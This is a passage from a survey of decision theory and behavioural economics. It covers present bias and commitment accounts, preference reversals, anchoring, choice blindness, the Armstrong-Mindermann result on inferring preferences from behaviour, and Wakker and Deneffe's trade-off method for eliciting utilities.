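She could also bind herself in advance, or precommit. On day 0 she would pay up to £14 (84 minus 70) for an arrangement that guaranteed she would wait. Strotz took his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because of uncertainty, since someone who may need the money on day 30 has good reason not to commit to waiting.

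Laibson pointed out that anything hard to sell quickly, such as a house or a pension, limits what its owner can spend on impulse. More than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was hard to sell quickly. This is weak evidence that people want to limit their own spending, because they have other reasons to own houses and pensions.

Finally, she could resolve to wait and then do it. This would get her the £120 without paying anyone, but Strotz denied that it would be rational. On day 30 waiting is worth 84 to her and taking the money is worth 100, and he thought her earlier preference for waiting gave her no reason to choose the worse option. Someone who thinks it does give her a reason must reject decision-tree separability, the assumption that only the options still open matter, on which the money-pump arguments depend.

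Alternatively, she may value keeping her resolutions. If keeping this one is worth more than 16 to her on day 30, she prefers to wait and has no conflict to overcome. Her choice alone wouldn't show which explanation was right. Strotz thought upbringing could teach some people to discount at a constant rate so thoroughly that their tastes change, while others only learn to act as if they discounted that way, and lapse into occasional binges.

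### Commitment accounts in the Philippines

If people know about their present bias, some should want to restrict their own access to money. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank on Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, picked at random, an account that locked their savings until a date they chose or until they reached a savings goal they set. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one.

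The survey had asked whether people would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were more patient about the distant choice. Women in this group were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, although the estimate was imprecise. The difference for men was 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

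After a year, the savings of clients offered the account had risen by an average of 411 pesos more than those of clients in a control group. This was about $8, or roughly 80 per cent of their original balance. A difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if the offer had no effect.

Another group of clients got a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of the new account. Clients offered the account didn't have a reliably larger average increase in their balance than this group, but those clients were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their balance at all. This suggests that the lock helped some people, though half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

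Binding oneself can also backfire. *When Commitment Fails*, by Anett John, reports another Philippine experiment, with 913 people. John offered clients a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing one. Savings rose a great deal on average, but 55 per cent of the clients who took the plan defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

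The woman waiting for £120 could make the same mistake. On day 30 she would give up to £16 to take the £100 at once. If she had agreed to a penalty of only £10, she would pay it and keep £90. On day 0 that result is worth 63 to her, less than the 70 she would have had with no commitment.

### Three kinds of change

Participants in the Philippine survey answered both questions on the same day. Researchers often treat people who are more patient about the distant choice as time inconsistent, but this assumes they will be just as impatient in six months as they are now. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested that assumption by asking the same people again later.

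He used three questions, each about how much a student would have to receive a week later to give up $100.

| Question | Asked in | $100 paid in | Larger sum paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | week 0 | week 0 | week 1 |
| Advance | week 0 | week 4 | week 5 |
| Follow-up | week 4 | week 4 | week 5 |

If a student's impatience doesn't depend on how far off the payments are, her immediate and advance answers match. Halevy calls this stationarity. If her preferences don't depend on the date she is asked, her immediate and follow-up answers match, which he calls time invariance. She is time consistent only if her advance and follow-up answers match, because only these two questions concern the same payments on the same dates. If any two of these pairs match, the third must too.

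A student who distrusts the experimenter at first might demand more for waiting from week 0 to week 1 than from week 4 to week 5. If the experimenter returns in week 4, the student may then be trusting enough to give the same answer she gave in advance. Her impatience then depends on delay, but she keeps to her plan. Another student might demand the same amount for both waits when asked in week 0, showing no sign of present bias, but run short of cash by week 4 and break the plan.

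The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's wine example, from a 2017 blog post, also shows that preferences can violate stationarity and still be consistent. The person in it never disagrees with her later self about whether to have wine on a given day. Schwarz thinks consistency has some appeal as a requirement on preferences, but stationarity has none.

Halevy's main experiment gave these results for 117 first-year economics students in Vancouver.

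| Answers that match | Share of students | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | Yes |
| Advance and follow-up only | 13% | Yes |
| Immediate and advance only | 21% | No |
| Immediate and follow-up only | 10% | No |
| None | 21% | No |

A researcher who asked only in week 0 would have misjudged many of the students. Of the 51 whose immediate and advance answers differed that week, 15 turned out to be consistent, and of the 66 whose answers matched, 25 changed their minds later. Laibson's formula requires the immediate and follow-up answers to match and both to be higher than the advance answer, and only three students in the whole group fitted that pattern exactly.

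Exact matching is a strict test, because a student whose answers differ by a single dollar fails it. If answers a dollar apart count as the same, 60 per cent of the students were consistent. Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students who didn't know they would choose again, and 56 per cent of them were consistent by the looser standard.

Some students may have been inconsistent because they needed cash. Of the 37 who were more impatient in week 4 than they had planned to be, 18 had turned down even the highest sum on offer, $110 paid a week later, in at least one of the two choices with an immediate payment. As in Rotterdam and Paris, answers about payments don't directly show how students value spending.

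Other studies that Halevy reviews differ widely on how many people are more patient about distant choices. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger found this in 17 per cent of people when every payment came after at least a short delay, while Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin found it in 54 per cent. Some of these studies used hypothetical questions and others real payments, so the figures don't all measure the same thing. Researchers would also need to ask the same people again later to find out how many would break their plans.

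### Are tastes stable?

Halevy's two explanations, distrust and lack of cash, attribute a change in choices to a change in circumstances. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain nearly all changes in behaviour this way. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for changes in prices and incomes.

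In their explanation, people get utility from outcomes they produce with goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, and not directly from the goods or hours. A woman who listens to a lot of music becomes better at enjoying it. Suppose she values her time at £10 an hour, and an hour's listening gives her one unit of appreciation at age 20 and two at 40. The cost of a unit has fallen from £10 to £5, so she produces more appreciation, although her taste for it hasn't changed.

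Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the pleasure of each dose. Suppose a dose at first produces ten units of euphoria and later only five. Each unit now takes twice as much heroin, so the user might settle for eight units instead of ten. But eight units take 1.6 doses, so he uses more heroin than before even though he gets less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker treated advertising similarly. If an advertiser convinces people that a necklace brings more prestige than they had thought, their desire for prestige stays the same, but they will pay more for the necklace because they see it as a cheaper way of getting prestige.

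The approach explains some changes that people often attribute to taste. After an economy develops, for example, older people may be slower to adopt new ways of life because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new skills. Saying only that older people prefer the old ways would not explain why they do.

Nobody can directly observe units of appreciation or euphoria. If the heroin user had cut back from ten units to four, he would have needed only 0.8 of a dose, and his use would have fallen. Stigler and Becker can therefore explain rising use by assuming that his demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost, and falling use by assuming that it responds strongly. They suggest estimating that response separately, which would make the theory easier to test. Without such a restriction, an economist can explain any change in behaviour by supposing that some hidden skill has grown or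 declined.

Stigler and Becker admitted that they had no direct proof of their thesis, and asked economists to judge it by how useful its explanations were. Usefulness is a good reason to look for changed circumstances before changed tastes, but it doesn't show that tastes never change.

Present bias is harder for them to explain, because they held that truly stable preferences leave no room for discounting the future. Distrust or a lack of cash might explain why someone takes £100 today over £120 tomorrow, but not why she would lock up her savings for no extra interest. A defender of stable tastes could reply that the lock protects her money from relatives, a possibility that Ashraf and colleagues took seriously. If so, people who live with no other adult should have less use for the account. The 34 such people in Ashraf and colleagues' data were neither more nor less likely than others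 to open one, but they were too few to settle the question.

Even if Stigler and Becker are right, an analyst can't measure a person's utilities once and rely on them for life. The woman's utilities for evenings of music, measured when she is 20, will be out of date when she is 40. Her utilities for appreciation might still hold, but the analyst would have to find out how much appreciation an evening now gives her before advising her on whether to buy a concert subscription.

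## Whether there is a settled preference behind the answers (1971 to now)

When the same woman's answers give £400 two different utilities, she may have a settled preference that one of the questions distorted, in which case one utility is nearer the truth. Or she may have had no exact preference about £400 until the analyst asked, and then put one together from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If her preference is constructed, there is no true number for a better question to recover.

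### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people mostly looked at the chances when they chose between bets, and at the amount to win when they put a price on a bet. They therefore thought they could design pairs in which people would choose one bet but price the other higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs such as the following:

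- The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot in every pair from which they had chosen the safe bet. The table shows how often choices and prices disagreed in all three experiments.

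| Experiment | Students | Method | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% of such choices | 6% of such choices |
| Second | 66 | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Real play, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because someone who pays $3 for a bet that wins $16 ends up only $13 ahead. It allows none with selling prices, yet the experiment that used selling prices produced far more of the predicted reversals than the one that used buying prices.

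Careless answers can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each student had one true ranking of the two bets and sometimes misreported it. The version of this model that came closest to the data implied equal numbers of reversals in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5 per cent of all answers were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1 per cent were in the other.

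In the first experiment, students asked on average $3.56 more than the expected value for the long shots, but 7 cents less for the safe bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic think this is because people who price a bet start from the amount to win and then adjust downwards for everything else. A long shot needs a much larger adjustment than a safe bet, and people stop too soon. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, though his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

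The third experiment gave students reasons to answer carefully. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for money, under a payment rule from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak that made stating their true prices the best strategy. They also answered each question three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after she showed them a money pump, and two refused.

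Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of one interview. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The experimenter sold him the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401. He saw at once that he was 149 points down and could go on losing. But when she suggested that he lower his price for the long shot to 399, he said the bet was worth more to him than that, though he wouldn't have been happier playing it. He agreed that something had to change but couldn't find anything he was willing to change.

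### Trying to make the reversals disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed explanations that would leave the theory of choice intact. Students might not bother to think about imaginary money, or might be indifferent between the bets. They might ask high prices out of habit, as sellers do, or behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment.

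Grether and Plott designed their own version to rule these out. They let students say they were indifferent, and paid them for only one decision, picked at random, so that earlier winnings couldn't affect later choices. They also asked some students what amount of money was exactly as good as the bet, without mentioning selling.

The reversals remained. Among students who got a fixed fee whatever they answered, those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent among students who played for money. Reversals in the other direction stayed below 15 per cent in both groups. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same behaviour among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lost money on average.

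Economic theorists found a gap in this evidence in the 1980s. Under the payment rule, someone who violates independence might have good reason to misstate his price. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman fixed this in 1990 by using the prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, so that nobody could gain by putting a higher price on the bet they liked less. Reversals were still common. Most came from people overpricing long shots. Those who had priced a long shot above a sure sum often took the sum when given the choice.

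### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Many people are unfamiliar with bets, and might give steadier prices for things they buy. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. For each product, the students first wrote whether they would buy it for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then wrote the most they would pay. Each answer had a chance of deciding a real purchase.

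The number contains no information about a keyboard, but it strongly affected what students would pay for one. The table compares the average prices students would pay in the fifth of the class with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
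| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. The students' rankings were much steadier than the prices they gave. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a woman would consider paying $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, she could answer either way. If she says yes to the ordinary wine, she has to say yes to the rare one too, and her top price for each must now be at least $25. Her later answers will be consistent with one another because she remembers the first, which was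 close to arbitrary.

This weakens the usual test of a utility function. Davidson and his colleagues at Stanford checked a student's scale against new bets, and when it predicted his choices, they took this as evidence that the scale measured something real. The check rules out random answers, but a person who answered the first few questions arbitrarily and then stayed consistent with those answers could also pass it.

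A second experiment used an experience with no market price. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked two thirds of them whether they would hear it again, for 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in the other. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, nine times in all. The average was about 60 cents among people first asked about 50 cents, 40 cents among those asked about 10 cents, and 44 cents among those asked about neither. The difference did not fade with repetition.

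Later experiments suggest that these effects were unusually large. When another team reran the noise experiment, it found a difference of 28.57 per cent between the two anchors, about half the original, according to Data Colada, a blog that examines research in psychology. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Across 53 studies of anchors and prices, the average effect is moderate, and smaller than the early experiments found. Anchors seem to change people's valuations, but typically by less than the threefold differences in the table.

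### Defending a choice one did not make

People can usually give reasons for what they choose, which suggests that they know what they want. In 2005 the Swedish psychologist Petter Johansson, with Lars Hall and others, tested how far these reasons depend on what people actually chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

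People noticed at once in about 13 per cent of the swaps. Adding everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The others explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness.

The effect occurs with tastes, smells and moral opinions as well as faces. At a supermarket in 2010, the same research group had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one, then asked them to sample their choice again but secretly gave them the other. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, the group reversed the meaning of two statements after people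 had rated them, and 69 per cent of the 160 people accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

A person may have had a real preference between the faces while choosing and then forgotten it. Choice blindness is therefore mainly evidence against relying on people's explanations. But in a 2014 experiment, the group also found that people who hadn't noticed a swap were more likely to choose the swapped-in face when they saw the same pair again. Believing that they preferred it had apparently made them prefer it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) generalise from such findings and treat any attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in how it forms.

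### The case for discovered preferences

Most of these experiments put people in an unfamiliar situation, ask them once, and offer little reward for thinking hard. Plott interpreted such results differently in 1996. His discovered preference hypothesis is that people have consistent preferences but must find out what they are through practice, feedback and choices that matter. In his account, people's first answers are impulsive. Their choices become more systematic with experience, and eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing sensibly.

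The experiments above give him some support. Nine of the 11 students in the interviews changed an answer once they understood the problem, and Ariely's students agreed almost unanimously about which keyboard or wine was better. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found more direct evidence by having people value bets in repeated auctions. In the first round, reversals were as common as usual. By the fifth, most prices agreed with the person's choices, and the few remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as random mistakes would. Collins and James (2015) contrast this result with Grether and Plott's earlier variations, in which the reversals persisted.

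In a study published in 2003, the economist John List found a similar effect of experience at a market for sports memorabilia. He gave people one of two items of similar value, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If people know which they prefer, about half should swap. About 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped, but only 23 per cent of ordinary visitors did.

Repetition can also bring people's valuations together without helping them discover their preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the last market price, though they could not learn from that price what a lottery was worth to them. Two groups that start from different prices should end up with the same valuations if people are discovering their preferences, but each group should settle near its own starting price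 if the market is shaping those preferences.

Evidence is mixed on whether markets reduce the effect of an anchor. Ariely and colleagues report that market forces do not necessarily reduce it. A later experiment was designed to test whether trading removes the effect, but it found no anchoring effect and so could not test this.

Plott's hypothesis is most convincing for things people choose often, with results they can see, such as groceries. It helps much less with the violinist, who will decide about the orchestra once. When an analyst asks about careers or operations, few people have had any chance to discover their preferences.

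### Keeping only the choices that no frame reverses

Economists who want to advise people or judge policies can't wait until everyone has had enough practice. Many have tried to identify what a person would choose without mistakes and use that to measure what is good for her. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that uses only choices and makes no claim about what lies behind them.

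They separate what a person can choose from the circumstances in which she chooses, such as the order of the options, the date or an anchor. Other economists call these circumstances the frame. A frame affects choice but shouldn't affect how good the options are for her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that x is better than y for a person only if

she never chooses y when x is also available, in any frame.

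If she chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another, the rule ranks neither above the other.

The rule can't rank options in a circle, even when the person's choices form one. By the prices he gave, the student who valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400 would take the long shot over 500 points, and 500 points over the safe bet, but he also chose the safe bet over the long shot. If he must pick from all three and picks the safe bet, he has chosen it while 500 points were available, so the rule no longer ranks 500 points above it. If he picks 500 points, the rule no longer ranks the long shot above 500 points, and if he picks the long shot, it no longer ranks the safe bet above the long shot.

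The rule can leave a lot undecided. Suppose a student would pay at most $16 for the keyboard after a low anchor and at most $56 after a high one, which were the averages at the two ends of Ariely's class. With either anchor, she prefers the keyboard to $10 and prefers $70 to the keyboard. At any price between $16 and $56, the rule doesn't determine whether buying it would be good for her.

The same happens when the question is asked on different dates. Suppose the present-biased woman, with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, chooses between £100 on day 30 and a larger sum on day 31. On day 0 she says she will wait for anything above £100, but by day 30 she will wait only for more than about £143. If the date of the question counts as a frame, her preference is undecided for every sum in between, including the £120 she planned to wait for.

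Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If she misread the price of a keyboard, the analyst learns little about her preferences from the purchase. Discarding such choices would shrink the gap in some cases, but it doesn't obviously help with the anchor, because the question about her social security number gave her no false information and neither price is clearly the mistake.

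### The missing inner chooser

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the project of removing mistakes to find true preferences. They argued that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell interferes with them through faulty memory, overreaction and lapses in concentration. Economists who correct for this interference assume that the inner agent exists, but psychologists have never found one.

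A version of their argument concerns a woman in a cafeteria who takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. An economist who calls one of these choices a mistake needs to say what the mistake was. She may know exactly what both foods contain and how she will feel afterwards. Even with perfect memory, attention and logic, she might still want the cake more when she sees it first. Logic doesn't require her to want it equally in both positions, so removing all her reasoning errors might not leave one consistent preference.

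The objection also applies to formulas that correct a person's answers for distorted probabilities. Such a formula produces a consistent utility function from inconsistent answers, but it doesn't show that the person had that function in mind or would accept it if she reasoned better.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists don't need to believe in an inner rational agent. They can ask what a person would prefer if she avoided specific errors, and treat the answer as evidence about what is good for her. For example, a doctor can discount a patient's choice because the patient misread a leaflet, without claiming that there is a perfectly rational patient inside him. Bernheim has similarly argued that a choice is a mistake when the person misunderstood what she was choosing. An analyst can establish that misunderstanding without knowing her true preferences.

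These replies work well for misread leaflets and prices, where everyone can agree on the error. They don't resolve the cafeteria case, and the defenders can accept that in such cases there may be no settled preference to recover. The disagreement is about how many cases are like the cafeteria. Sugden would stop trying to satisfy corrected preferences and instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then choose.

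### Arguments that people have no utility function

Contributors to online rationality forums have pushed the doubts further. The post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that a complicated enough utility function could describe any person, but doubts that the description would be useful. It recommends decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves back and forth between possible results. Each result she considers adds weight for or against an action, and she takes the first action to gather enough weight.

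For example, action A gains 200 if a certain event happens and loses 200 if it doesn't, while action B loses 500 if it happens and gains 500 if it doesn't. If these figures are utilities and the event has an even chance, both actions have an expected utility of 0. A person who thinks mostly about the event happening will choose A, but on another day she may think mostly about it not happening and choose B. This would explain why Mosteller and Nogee's players sometimes accepted a bet and sometimes refused it. In the theory's 1993 version, however, she still has fixed utilities for the results.

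One reader answered that economists predict behaviour well by assuming simple utility functions, since people buy less of a thing when its price rises. The post's author agreed that this can be a useful simplification. But as Ariely and colleagues point out, the economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that even people who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a thing at a higher price. So the prediction can be right whether or not people have utility functions.

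Answers can also depend on the order of the questions because an earlier question leads the person to learn something relevant to a later one. In *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, MacIver imagines choosing between $100 and a prize of $200 that he will get only if a very hard logic puzzle has a solution. He takes the $100, because solving the puzzle isn't worth the effort. If an interviewer had first offered him the $200 on condition that one particular solution was correct, he would have checked it, since checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Having found that it worked, he would then have chosen the $200 in the original question too. An analyst who saw only the two series of answers might wrongly conclude that he had constructed a new preference, when his desire for money was unchanged and he had only learned that the puzzle had a solution.

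### One act and two opposite explanations

Even if a person has a settled utility function, her behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), while studying how a computer could learn what people want by watching them. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

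The observer has to explain this behaviour with two things. One is a reward function R, a set of numbers for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which covers everything that turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, her biases and her mistakes. If π stands for her behaviour, an explanation fits when

p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that any reward function R can fit the person's policy π. The observer can always suppose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Such a planner is bizarre, but no observation contradicts it.

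A less bizarre case comes from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Only a player holding both remaining tens could beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. One explanation is that she wants his money and has correctly worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Another is that she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, so she called because she wrongly concluded from his manner that he must have the tens. In this hand, whatever is good for one goal is equally bad for the other, yet Alice makes the same call whether she wants to win and reasons well or wants to lose and reasons poorly.

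We would normally decide between them by watching Alice play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this works only because we already assume a lot about how people think. If she folds a winning hand, we infer that she wants Bob to win. An observer without those assumptions could equally suppose that she wants the money and has a planner that goes wrong whenever she knows his cards.

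The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

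- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she wants least.

Each of these explanations needs a program for her behaviour plus a few extra lines. A sensible explanation also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. To describe anchoring, for example, it would need to specify why a random number affects her price for chocolates more than her price for wine. This makes it longer, so a search for the simplest explanation would not select it.

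Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. They can't prove it because nobody has an exact definition of a sensible explanation. Their results about length also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol.

Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. Take whatever explanation is correct, reverse every number in the reward function, and give the person a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out:

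(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The new explanation fits just as well and is only slightly longer, because reversing a sign twice takes very little code. So even if the sensible explanation were among the simplest, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from one in which the person wants the exact opposite. Someone who tried to help her by acting on the wrong one would do as much harm as possible. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is no safe compromise. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function that fits her behaviour, the result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

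Looking inside the person might help. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could see whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But he would first have to know which part of the program represented the cards, and that would be harder to work out in a brain.

The theorem doesn't imply that people's wants are unknowable. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions. An observer can't learn them from behaviour alone and has to start with them.

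But people don't share all such assumptions. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. An analyst takes a side in this dispute by treating the violinist's 0.8 as a misjudged chance rather than as the considered caution that Buchak allows.

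## Elicitation that allows for distorted probabilities and noisy answers (1996 to now)

An analyst can measure a person's preferences wrongly even if those preferences are settled. With the older questions, the analyst calculates utilities from the stated probabilities, so the results are wrong whenever the person treats those probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

Suppose a woman values every pound equally but treats an even chance of winning as if it were 0.42. She will find a certain £420 as good as an even chance of £1,000 or nothing. The analyst therefore gives £420 a utility of 0.5, although its true utility is 0.42. She will then value an even chance of £420 or nothing at £176, and the analyst will give £176 a utility of 0.25 instead of 0.176. The resulting utility curve bends like Bernoulli's, although her true one is straight.

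### The weighting function

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a formula for this distortion in 1992. For gains, a stated probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

| Stated probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

People described by this curve exaggerate small chances and play down large ones. In a gamble with two prizes, the better prize gets weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p), as in Buchak's formula with w in place of her function r. Some earlier theories weighted each chance separately, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that this leads to absurd choices. With a weight of 0.42 for each side of a coin, a toss between £100 and £101 would be worth about £84, so a person would rather have £90 for certain.

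An analyst who knew a person's probability weights could correct for the distortion, but the exact shape of the weighting curve is uncertain. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, plots Tversky and Kahneman's curves for gains and losses alongside two later estimates and a different formula. Even a perfectly estimated average curve might not fit the person being questioned.

### The trade-off method

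In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed questions that give the right utilities whatever the weights are. The analyst asks the woman to compare two gambles on the same coin. The first pays £200 on heads and £100 on tails. The second pays nothing on tails, and the analyst raises its prize for heads until she finds the two gambles equally good. If this happens at £350, the analyst replaces the £200 with £350 and asks again, then does the same with her new answer.

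| Question | First gamble (heads, tails) | Second gamble (heads, tails) | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200, £100 | ?, £0 | £350 |
| 2 | £350, £100 | ?, £0 | £550 |
| 3 | £550, £100 | ?, £0 | £800 |

Let s be the weight she gives to heads. Her first answer means that

s·u(350) + (1 − s)·u(0) = s·u(200) + (1 − s)·u(100),

and therefore

s·(u(350) − u(200)) = (1 − s)·(u(100) − u(0)).

The second answer gives the same equation with u(550) − u(350) on the left, and the third gives it with u(800) − u(550). The right-hand side never changes, because the prizes for tails are always £100 and £0. Dividing by s leaves

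u(350) − u(200) = u(550) − u(350) = u(800) − u(550).

If £200 has a utility of 0 and £800 a utility of 1, then £350 has a utility of 1/3 and £550 a utility of 2/3. The analyst can work this out without knowing s. Each equal step in utility takes more money than the last (£150, then £200, then £250), so her utility curve really is concave.

The weight does affect the size of the steps. Someone who values every pound equally and gives the coin's 50% chance a weight of 0.5 would ask for £100 more each time, while someone with the same utilities and a weight of 0.42 would ask for about £138 more. Both give evenly spaced answers, so the analyst correctly draws a straight line for each.

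The two prizes for tails must both be lower than all the prizes for heads, or both higher. Otherwise heads might be the better side in one question and the worse side in another, and its weight could change.

Because the probability cancels, the analyst can use an event whose probability nobody knows, such as whether an operation will succeed. The analyst can even say just that one result will "probably" happen, as long as the person understands the word the same way each time. Wakker and Deneffe point out that even with the dice in the Stanford experiment, a student who gave an even chance too little weight would have seemed too cautious.

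The method also works for the farmer who values money twice as much in a drought. If she receives all the adjusted prizes in a drought, her answers show the shape of her utility for money in a drought, but we can't use them to work out how likely she thinks a drought is.

### How the three methods compare

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method in two classroom experiments with imaginary outcomes. In the first, students and medical residents imagined they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. How long they would live depended on both the operation and the disease. The questions began at 6 years of life, and the side outcomes were 2 and 5 years. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. In the second, students and finance researchers chose between foreign investments whose returns depended on an election.

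The participants then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range, and many also gave probability equivalents. The table compares the results for the outcome halfway up each person's utility scale.

| | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway outcome by trade-offs, as a share of the range | 46% | 48% |
| Halfway outcome by certainty equivalents | 39% | 46% |
| Probability equivalent of the trade-off halfway outcome (0.5 if consistent) | 0.70 | 0.56 |

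The trade-off curves for years of life and money have nearly the same shape, but the older questions make people look much more cautious about years than about money. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that utility is about equally curved for both, and that the extra caution about life comes from how people respond to risk.

This is reasonable but not proven. The trade-off questions always came first, and only 20 people gave probability equivalents for years of life. For money, the certainty equivalents didn't differ reliably from the trade-offs. Of the 81 people asked trade-off questions, 16 added the same amount each time, which produces a straight-line utility function. That may reflect their utilities or just an easy way to answer.

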